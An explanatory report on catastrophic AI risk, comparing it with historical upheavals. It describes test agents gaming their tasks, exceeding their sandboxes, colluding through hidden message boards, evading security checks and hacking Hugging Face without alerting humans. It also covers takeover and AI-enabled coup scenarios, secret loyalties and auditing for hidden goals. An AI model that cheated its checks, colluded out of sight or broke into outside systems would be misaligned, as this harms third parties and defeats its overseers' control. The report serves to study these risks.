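- The systems will be able to resist correction.
- They will have the means to do harm on an enormous scale.

All four premises have to be true, so small disagreements about each become a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the result is 6 per cent, and at 20 per cent it is less than 0.2 per cent.

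#### Capable systems

AISI's tests and the faster pace of AI research make it reasonable to expect much more capable systems. However, AI has improved most on tasks that a computer can mark, such as breaking into a network or passing a programming test. To resist people all over the world, an AI would need sound judgement over months without quick feedback. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it used AI agents to read the records and found that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. This weakness is a good argument that current systems could not take control, but companies are working hard to remove it.

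#### Unintended goals

Developers train a model by rewarding it for results, rather than writing goals into it. The model may learn to get the reward in a way they did not want, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives an example from training. An agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded it for the result.

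But cheating on a test is very different from seeking power. The agent in this example had at most the goal of passing, and no reason to pursue anything once the task was over. Models also learn a great deal about ordinary human values from their training text, and usually act accordingly. To be dangerous in the way the argument requires, a system would need a goal that lasted across many tasks and that people stood in the way of. Nobody has shown that training tends to produce such goals, although companies do train models to persist at long tasks, which could make such goals more likely.

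#### Resisting correction

An AI system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more money, computers and influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. A system could therefore have a reason to avoid being shut down even if it did not hate people or value survival for its own sake.

An AI system with a reason to resist human control may still be unable to do so. People supply the chips and electricity that AI systems run on, and the owner of a data centre can shut it down. Companies can also use other AI systems to watch for suspicious behaviour. But someone has to notice the problem and be willing to act. A capable system might behave well while people are watching, or copy itself to other computers without their owners' knowledge. A company or army that depends on the system might also be slow to switch it off.

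#### Harm on an enormous scale

An AI system trying to kill many people would face the same practical obstacles as a human attacker, and it has no hands to do the physical work. It would also have a reason to hold back, because it would soon stop running if it killed the workers needed in power stations and chip factories.

This objection is strong while machines depend on people. It would be much weaker if robots ran most factories and power stations, and an AI system could wait for that. Meanwhile, it could pay people to do physical work for it or deceive them into doing it. Unlike Aum Shinrikyo, it could also run thousands of copies of itself without recruiting anyone or risking defections.

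### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents acting against their developer's wishes began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI gave the agents 898 tasks in isolated environments, with the usual safeguards turned off. The tasks included 198 that no model had solved, some of which were probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up, so many looked for ways to cheat.

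OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but on 8 July 2026 agents began leaving messages for one another in a service they all used to download software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information that might help the group. Some got onto the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, breaking into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July.

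The AI systems did this mainly to fool the program they believed was marking their work. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for answers to the tasks, but METR found that most were more interested in how the marking worked. They expected the program to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not set up that check, so the systems could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

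Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to join the attack, and one vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to data, on the grounds that this would be manipulation. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June staff found an earlier message board after a security alert, but decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July agents overloaded the service they were using, and it stopped working. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before agents set up the new message board. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised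 only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then stopped the evaluation, and by 25 July it had halted all work with the research model that had done most of the hacking.

#### Which premises does it support?

The incident is strong evidence that AI systems can do skilled work without human direction, at least in hacking. It also shows that training can produce behaviour the developer did not intend. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts increasingly often. But it found no sign that the agents had goals beyond succeeding at their tasks, and METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose. The incident therefore supports only a weak form of the premise about unintended goals.

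The evidence on whether AI agents resist correction is mixed. Agents deliberately evaded automated security checks, and about 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained commands that agents had faked, all of which were small tests. On 19 July, agents based on another internal model used material left over from the earlier break-in to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. But both investigations found very little effort to deceive human reviewers, and OpenAI's shutdown worked. When their access disappeared, some agents noted that a password had expired or waited for the service to come back. The agents may never have known that a person was trying to stop them.

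The incident also did not test whether AI systems would do harm on a large scale. In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent gained the power to delete Hugging Face's computers and decided not to use it because of the ethical risk. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had nothing to gain from destruction. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

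METR's account also has an unusual weakness. The records were so long that its investigators relied on agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have detected any.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. It says the instructions and controls in its public products can make such behaviour more than 100 times less likely. Those protections are important for ordinary users, but companies often test their newest models before adding them. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven attackers out of 700, though seven might not have achieved what hundreds did together. Agents from Anthropic and Meta had also broken out of their test environments by the autumn, so impossible tasks at OpenAI are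 unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Why a full loss of control would probably exceed the war

People could regain control after a limited failure. If an uncontrolled system caused a serious accident or a wave of cyberattacks before its owners shut it down, the deaths would probably be far below 70 million, for the same reasons that limit human attackers. The system could kill more people only if it started an epidemic or drew nuclear powers into a war.

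A system that people could not stop would be much more dangerous than an epidemic or a conventional enemy. A disease does not plan, and it usually becomes less deadly as people gain immunity. Human enemies usually stop fighting when the other side surrenders, because they want to rule the survivors or go home. An AI system that regarded people as a threat to its goals would have less reason to stop, since any survivors might try to switch it off or build a rival. Even a system indifferent to people might take the land and energy they need to live. Deaths could then run into the billions, which is why experts who worry about loss of control often estimate the probability of extinction.

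However, such a system would not have to kill anyone. People might be useful or harmless to it, or it might need to control only a few resources. A system strong enough to escape correction would also be strong enough to prevent rebellion without violence. Even if no one died, people would have lost the ability to govern themselves, which would be a larger political change than the war caused.

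## Could AI let a few people take power or leave most people without influence?

People could also lose control of their government to other people. In March 1920 mutinous German troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days. Any government needs many people to carry out its orders, which gives those people some power over it. If AI could do their work, they might lose that power.

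### Mass armies and political rights

People who argue that rulers share power with those they need usually point to the world wars, when governments depended on more people at once than ever before. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, raising the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million. Women in France, Italy and Japan gained the vote in 1944 and 1945.

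Taxes on the rich rose sharply too. The top rate of American income tax went from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918, and reached 94 per cent in 1944. Scheve and Stasavage argued in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that mass mobilisation led to such increases because people wanted the wealthy to bear a fairer share of the war's burden. Their research on income and inheritance taxes, summarised by Good Authority, found that mass warfare mattered more than the arrival of electoral democracy. The inheritance tax data covered 19 countries and two centuries. According to Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion about income tax by looking at wars in which more than 2 per cent of the population served.

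The historian Walter Scheidel went further in *The Great Leveler* (2017), where he argued that large falls in inequality have nearly always come from mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or deadly epidemics. In Japan, the share of all income going to the richest 1 per cent fell from about 20 per cent in 1938 to about 6 per cent in 1945.

But the link between fighting and gaining rights is weak. The Netherlands stayed out of the First World War and still introduced universal male suffrage in 1917. Switzerland called up about a tenth of its population in 1939, yet Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany put a larger share of their economies into the war than any democracy did, but gave their people no say in government.

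In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare led to higher taxes on the rich only where the elite lacked the economic resources to prevent them. Much of the fall in Japanese inequality came from bombing, inflation and wartime controls, not from bargaining.

It is also unclear why military service mattered. According to The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, their explanation depends on the arguments about fairness that campaigners used. If those arguments mattered, rather than the ability to threaten a strike, people might keep some influence after their government stopped needing them, as long as those in power still cared about treating them fairly.

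The history since 1945 is only partly reassuring. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich* describes how supporters of high taxes on the rich lost ground as memories of the wars faded. The top American income tax rate had fallen to 28 per cent by 1988. But nobody lost the vote when the United States ended conscription in 1973, or when most of Western Europe did so after the Cold War. Those governments still needed their citizens to work and pay taxes, so this does not show what would happen if AI replaced both soldiers and workers.

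### States that can do without their citizens

80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* argues that industrial countries needed educated and informed citizens to use new technology and stay competitive, which helped democracy flourish, and that human-level AI could reverse this.

Oil states already get most of their income without taxing their citizens' work, so they offer a partial test of how a state funded by AI might treat its people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that a future state living off taxes on AI would, like oil states, have little incentive to look after its people. The paper overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens, though citizens can't vote their rulers out.

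Political scientists disagree about whether oil is to blame for this. Michael Ross found that oil wealth helps dictatorships survive. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil in 1969, and it has remained one, so strong institutions may survive if they exist before the money arrives. That supports the paper's proposal to tax the use of AI early, while governments still depend on workers.

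### How AI could help someone seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examined a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson also discussed it on the podcast AXRP (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025). In a military coup, some officers seize important sites and convince the rest of the army that resistance is hopeless. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the legal limits on his power.

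Either kind can fail if enough people refuse to cooperate. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, he sent soldiers to parliament. Many held back, and the lawmakers who got inside voted within hours to end martial law.

#### Machines loyal to one person

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. He would then depend much less on people who might refuse an illegal order, leak a plan or go on strike. Resistance of this kind defeated Kapp and Yoon. Governments would have a legitimate reason to buy military AI if their rivals were buying it too, so the purchases would not necessarily alarm anyone.

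But replacing an army would take years, and much of the change would be visible. Parliament would have to pay for the machines. It could insist that they obey the law rather than a particular person, and that they come from several companies.

#### Secret loyalties

Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to him. The models would behave normally until governments and armies relied on them. Parliaments and courts could not prevent this unless they knew about it. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass this loyalty on to later models.

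Auditors might be able to detect a secret loyalty in an AI. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could use the model only as a customer would, and it failed. An army that bought AI without access to its internal workings and training data might therefore miss a secret loyalty that an independent auditor inside the company could find.

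#### Sole access to the best systems

A few people might also have sole use of the most capable AI for long enough to plan a coup, hack their opponents or design new weapons. Plotters normally need expert accomplices, any of whom may talk. If a plot needs 50 people and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that they all do is only about 8 per cent. A company boss or a president with thousands of copies of an expert AI system might need only a few accomplices.

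The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* applies this argument to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It draws on a Forethought scenario in which armies rely on autonomous weapons. Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else could disable some of these weapons and take over others, which might be enough to turn a constitutional crisis into the end of democracy.

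Companies can reduce the danger from terrorists and criminals by limiting access to such models to a few trusted users. But this gives those users a greater advantage over everyone else, which can increase the danger of power concentrating in a few hands.

A lead of a few months in AI might be enough to take power, since a coup can succeed in a day. The new rulers would then have to keep power after other people had similar AI.

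#### Could plotters trust the AI?

A comment in the forum discussion *AI-enabled coups* identifies another obstacle. Plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and they could not easily use people to supervise it. If the AI had its own goals, it might keep that power. This risk would deter careful plotters, though perhaps not reckless ones.

Copies of a model also tend to behave alike. Fifty copies would be less likely than fifty people to include one that would betray a coup plot. But if developers had trained the model to refuse to help with coups, all fifty would probably refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend such training, along with audits for secret loyalties and shared access to the most capable systems. These measures would do little good if the head of a company or government could secretly remove them.

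### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how most people could lose their influence without anyone deliberately taking it. For example, a city might replace its planning staff with AI because it was cheaper and made fewer mistakes. Developers would then use AI to write applications so long that only another AI had time to read them. Councillors would approve AI recommendations they could not understand. Each decision would be sensible on its own, and the council would still vote, but its members would no longer have much control over what the city built.

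Kulveit and colleagues think most people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government at the same time. Companies would replace workers, and then managers, with AI. AI systems would produce much of what people read and watch, and so influence what they want. Governments would run efficiently with little help from citizens. Losing influence in one area would make it harder to keep it in the others. For example, people without economic power would find it harder to change the law.

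The loss could be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of society and have no realistic way of regaining it. People would not meet that definition if their government used AI for most of its work but could still return to human staff.

The way individuals use AI today shows little sign of such a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the chatbot might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values, and found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different problem, because a person can make every private decision independently and still have no influence over the government.

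#### Ownership, votes and resistance

Critics have replied that people would own the AI systems. Rob Wiblin argued to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, that people would not lose income if all the profits from AI went to human owners. But most households would benefit only if governments taxed the owners or gave everyone a share. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also finds the economic argument unconvincing as stated. It takes more seriously the possibility that society might slowly drift out of human control because AI systems serve people somewhat badly, without ever trying to take power.

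People would also keep the right to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues. This is a good reply as long as the government obeys the laws that elected representatives pass, which the right to vote does not guarantee. The Soviet constitution of 1936 gave almost every adult the vote, but this did not change who ruled.

Reliable AI could help people defend their influence, because they could ask it whether a proposed change would leave them powerless. However, companies and governments run most AI systems, and may not want what their customers and citizens want. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether these organisations would still answer to people they no longer needed.

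Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario underestimates resistance. In the accounts he criticises, including Kulveit's, feedback only makes matters worse, and societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has already done, so movements for and against it could form before the technology is ready. He calls a sudden social break caused by such expectations a "social singularity".

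If Jedlička is right, a quiet loss of influence becomes less likely and open conflict over AI more likely. Resistance would have to come early enough, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer who can run the business without the strikers.

### Can AI talk people into it?

AI that could change people's minds would help anyone trying to gain power or weaken resistance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. The table compares their change of opinion with that of people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

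| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift towards the position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, and a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
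| The same debaters after coaching | Another eight hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI models | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 points |

The AI models seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

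The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity.

Most of the effect on opinions did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

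These results do not show that AI could control a whole electorate. Participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, whereas a campaign would have to get people's attention and compete with the friends and family they already trust. If a party held one such conversation with a tenth of voters, and each of those voters' opinions was still shifted by 1.9 points months later, the average across all voters would move by only about 0.2 points. That might decide a very close election, but a rival party could use AI too. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not test whether the conversations changed anyone's vote.

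Repeated conversations with a chatbot could influence people much more than a single one. Many people talk to chatbots every week, and the companies that run them could decide which political positions the chatbots argue for. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of many conversations would add up. Even if they did, a dictator would still need soldiers and officials, though persuasion might lead more of them to obey.

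### The political changes of 1933 to 1949

Hitler destroyed German democracy within months of taking office in 1933. After the war, West Germany, Italy and Japan became democracies, while communists took power in most of Eastern Europe and, in 1949, in China. The communist takeovers alone changed who governed about a quarter of humanity.

A coup in a single country would usually be smaller than that. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a dictatorship there would match these changes only if it used its AI and armed forces to dominate other countries, or if similar coups followed elsewhere. Gradual disempowerment could affect more people at once, because the same few companies sell AI systems around the world.

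But a new regime could last much longer than the ones that fought the war. Nazi Germany survived for 12 years, until foreign armies destroyed it. Dictatorships also end when the ruler dies without a clear successor, when his allies turn on him or when the people revolt. A ruler with loyal AI soldiers and officials would have fewer allies to fear and could put down a revolt without asking people to shoot their neighbours. If he dominated the whole world, no foreign army would be left to remove him.

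Even without a war, such a regime could last long enough to rival the Second World War on some political measures. If the nearly 350 million people in the territories the Axis powers conquered spent an average of four years under occupation, the total was about 1.4 billion person-years. A dictatorship over the same number of people, roughly the population of the United States today, would reach more than twelve times that total in fifty years. This comparison counts only how long people live under rulers they cannot remove, not how brutal those rulers are, and the Axis occupations killed millions.

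A takeover that killed almost no one at first could still lead to many deaths later. China's famine of 1959–61 began a decade after the communists took power and killed at least 15 million people. Mao's policies were a major cause, and nobody in China had the power to make him abandon them in time.

It would be very hard to tell in the first few years whether a regime was permanent. The Nazis expected their Reich to last a thousand years, and in 1985 few people expected communist rule in Eastern Europe to collapse within five years.

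## What do earlier upheavals tell us about AI?

Nobody has seen a society with advanced AI, so people who argue about its effects borrow from history. They tend to choose cases that suit what they already expect. Optimists mention the Industrial Revolution, which eventually made most people far richer, and pessimists mention Hiroshima or the Spanish conquest of Mexico. An analogy of this kind is good evidence only if:

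- the past upheaval had a cause that AI shares, and doesn't merely look similar;
- no difference between the two cases is large enough to change the result;
- nobody chose the case because of how it ended. Anyone who studied only successful coups would conclude that coups are easy.

### The Industrial Revolution

Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but wages adjusted for inflation rose by only 12 per cent. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. Allen argues that new machinery made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit doubled and profits took a larger share of national income at the expense of workers and landowners. Owners invested much of their profit in more machinery. By the middle of the century, there was enough machinery for wages to start rising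 in line with productivity, and they kept rising for decades.

AI could plausibly have the same effect. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If Allen is right, workers' pay could rise very little for a long time, even if AI benefits them in the end.

Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the explanation. He agrees that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output, but he finds that their share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the things workers bought, such as food and housing, rose in price faster than the things they made. If both had risen in price equally, the figures above would mean that labour's share fell by 23 per cent (1.12 ÷ 1.46 = 0.77). If the things workers bought became 30 per cent more expensive relative to the things they made, labour's share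 did not fall at all. Crafts concludes that economists looking for an example of rapid labour-saving technology badly reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere". On his view, part of the squeeze on workers had little to do with machines, so the squeeze is weaker evidence about AI.

The averages don't show what happened to the people whom machines replaced directly. Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820 and about 40,000 by 1850, and their pay collapsed well before most of them left the trade.

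The later recovery in wages is the part of the Industrial Revolution least likely to recur with AI. Factory owners who bought more machines also had to hire people to run them, so investment eventually raised wages. If AI and robots could run the new machines, further investment might do nothing for workers. People choose the Industrial Revolution as a comparison because of its size, not because of how it ended, which makes the choice less biased, but it is only one case. By this report's yardstick, it transformed society more than the war did, but over several generations. A similar change within a decade would give displaced workers much less time to move to other trades, though a pause in wage growth might also end sooner.

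### Printing and the wars of religion

In 2023, Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher compared generative AI with the invention of printing. Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Mainz around 1450, and after 1517 Martin Luther's followers used the press to spread his attack on the Catholic Church.

The economist Jared Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014) found that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Printers might have preferred cities that were already open to new ideas, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it had a press. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to have a press for reasons that had little to do with their religious views. Presses also helped cities to prosper. Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change*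 (2011) found that cities that acquired a press in the 1400s grew about 60 per cent faster in the following century than similar cities that did not.

Printing probably made Europe's religious division wider and harder to reverse, and rulers later fought over religion along with territory and succession. If printing caused these wars, it would be a precedent for destruction on a very large scale, since the Thirty Years War of 1618–48 probably killed 5 to 8 million people, or about 1 to 1.5 per cent of humanity. But that war began more than 160 years after Gutenberg's invention, and Catholic France joined on the Protestant side to weaken its Habsburg rivals. Bohemia had already fought a religious war in the 1420s, before anyone in Europe had a press, and Venice stayed Catholic despite being one of Europe's largest printing centres. Rubin's figure covers only printing's effect on the religious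 division, and nobody has a comparable figure for the division's effect on the wars.

AI makes it easier to write arguments and tailor them to each listener, much as printing made it easier to copy them. Printing weakened the authorities, since hundreds of independent printers owned the presses and a ruler who banned a book in one city could not stop it in the next. But AI could strengthen the authorities, because only a handful of companies run the leading models, which makes it easier for a government or a company to control the models' output.

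### The First World War

Charles Ferguson, a film-maker and former software entrepreneur, argued in a late 2024 column for Project Syndicate that the Industrial Revolution is the right comparison for AI's effect on jobs, and the First World War for AI weapons. He wrote that many people on both sides in 1914 expected a fairly painless war, but machine guns, artillery and gas killed enormous numbers of people. He fears that few leaders today understand how deadly AI weapons could be. Cheap drones already threaten tanks, ships and aircraft that cost far more. He leaves open whether such weapons will lead to wars without human combatants or to unprecedented slaughter, but finds the early evidence from Ukraine discouraging.

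Armies can't learn what a new weapon will do in a major war until both sides use it in large numbers. AI weapons share this problem and make it worse, because developers can change the software in days and rivals can't see that software.

Some people foresaw the kind of war that began in 1914. The Polish financier Ivan Bloch had predicted in the 1890s that modern firearms would force armies into trenches and a long stalemate. Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, privately expected a long and exhausting struggle, and Germany went to war anyway. Better information about AI weapons might therefore not be enough to prevent a war.

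The newest weapons caused a small share of the deaths in the First World War. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers, roughly 1 per cent of the military dead, while artillery, a much older weapon, probably caused more than half of the casualties. The death toll was so high because industrial states could keep millions of men in the field and supply them with shells for four years. AI weapons could add to the deaths in a war on that scale, but they would not cause one without a similar effort by the states involved.

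Comparing AI to 1914 means choosing a case in which people underestimated a weapon, whereas in the 1930s they overestimated one. British planners expected German bombers to kill about 600,000 people within two months, but bombing killed roughly 60,000 British civilians in the entire war. That exaggerated fear was one reason for British caution towards Hitler in 1938. The two cases suggest that leaders often misjudge untested weapons, but they give no reason to expect errors in one direction rather than the other.

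### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) draws on much older wars to argue that a small AI could take over the world without overwhelming superiority. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he controlled the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro reached the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor in an ambush. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal from states that sometimes had more guns than he did.

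The Spanish and Portuguese conquerors had somewhat better weapons than their opponents, but not enough to make them invincible. Kokotajlo thinks that skill at strategy and diplomacy explains much of the rest of their success, since Spain and Portugal had practised this kind of conquest elsewhere. They succeeded even though they knew little about the places they invaded and often fought each other. An AI might likewise need only a modest advantage, and it could win by acting through people. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and the advisers end up in charge.

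#### Disease and local allies

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed many people on both sides before the final siege of the capital. The Inca empire was suffering from both an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Critics therefore told Kokotajlo that disease was the main cause of the conquests. He replied that even if disease had cut the Americans' numbers by nine tenths, the invaders would still have been vastly outnumbered. They would have beaten a society 1,000 times their size instead of one 10,000 times their size. The critics objected that a society that loses most of its people also loses its leaders and its ability to organise. Kokotajlo added a warning that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the warning after reading three long books on the subject.

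Historians disagree about how deadly the first epidemic was. Robert McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* examines a claim that the records do not support the usual estimate that a third to a half of the Aztecs died in 1520. Afonso's campaigns are the best reply to the argument from disease because no epidemic helped him, although he captured ports rather than empires.

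The objection about allies is more damaging. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked the capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards were about 1 per cent of his army or less. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the idea that small groups of Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. According to the Publishers Weekly review of his book, the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples. It was also slow in places, and Spain did not fully control the Inca region until 1572.

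The Tlaxcalans and Spain's other allies had their own reasons for wanting to defeat the Aztecs, but Spain ended up ruling them too, in violation of treaties it had signed. Their experience is a more useful warning about AI than the story of a few hundred men defeating an empire. Rival states might each rely on AI systems to get ahead of the other, and find that the systems had become more powerful than either. But companies build AI systems, supply their electricity and can test them at length, whereas the Aztecs could not examine the Spanish before they landed.

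#### Were the cases cherry-picked?

Kokotajlo anticipated this objection. He had never heard of Afonso when he began writing, and found him by predicting that a third conqueror like Cortés and Pizarro must have existed around then. He also argued that the conquistadors had few failures to weigh against their successes.

The second claim is wrong. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. Hernando de Soto took more than 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539, lost about half of them and conquered nothing. The first Spanish attempts to take Yucatán also failed, as did Afonso's attempt to capture Aden in 1513. Kokotajlo says he has shown only that small forces *occasionally* win, and these failures are consistent with that. But "occasionally" could mean one attempt in three or one in thirty, and we can't tell which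 from the successes alone.

The consequences of European arrival for the people of the Americas were worse than those of the Second World War. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it led to about 56 million deaths by 1600, about a tenth of the world's population. Disease caused most of these deaths, though, and they occurred over about a century. AI can't infect people, so this is a precedent for a death toll caused by AI only if AI helps someone start an epidemic.

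### The Manhattan Project and Hiroshima

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would begin a similar project for superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle it safely. At the end of 2026 private companies still owned the leading American models, although the government had set up its Super Intelligence Force. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large AI companies, objects to the industry's use of the comparison because it makes any limit on AI development look unpatriotic.

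Garton Ash uses the same history to argue for more control. A few states tightly controlled nuclear weapons, whereas AI resembles "ten separate Manhattan projects", run by corporations in fierce competition. Even with that control and the evidence of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not come into force until 1970. An AI disaster would hit some countries and companies much harder than others, so it might unite them even less than Hiroshima did.

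In 1945, the hope that horror at the atomic bomb would lead countries to cooperate faded within months. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* revisits the magazine's coverage from that time. Days after Hiroshima, the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, called for a powerful world authority to control the bomb. By October, the magazine had judged world government unfeasible for the time being because Washington and Moscow feared each other more than they feared atomic destruction. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

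This part of the analogy holds up well. American and Chinese leaders now have a similar reason to put a rival's progress ahead of a shared danger, and so do competing companies. But people could easily misread the case by stopping at 1945, because the superpowers did later reach agreements. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 killed very few people, but within ten months they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. A near miss that frightened both leaders personally led to agreement much faster than the destruction of two cities in a third country. An AI incident might have the same effect if it threatened both Washington and Beijing.

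At least two differences make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon does nothing until a person decides to use it, and as The Nation points out, on a few important occasions someone refused to. AI agents can take harmful actions without an order. Inspectors can also look for uranium plants and missiles, but a model is a set of files that someone can copy. But training and running the most capable models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which governments could monitor.

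*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, objects to comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack. It warns that such comparisons could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous, and suggests nuclear winter as a closer match. The objection is strongest for slower routes to upheaval, such as a gradual loss of political influence, because people expecting a sudden catastrophe might miss them.

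#### Who is paying for it

The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (October 2026) that the main problem with comparing AI to the Manhattan Project is the difference in funding. The American government paid for the bomb and owned the factories, and the chemical company DuPont took a fee of one dollar for its part. Private investors are paying for AI in the hope of enormous profits. Tooze cites a colleague's observation that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

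The way companies finance data centres supports him. New Left Review describes a $30 billion data centre in Louisiana that Meta will lease from its joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, with bondholders providing most of the money. Another of Tooze's newsletters, *AI in the bond market*, cites an estimate by Apollo Global Management that by 2030 five of America's ten largest investment-grade corporate borrowers will be companies building giant data centres. If Gopinath's estimate of the losses in an AI crash is roughly right, a government that stopped AI development could wipe out trillions of dollars of its citizens' savings.

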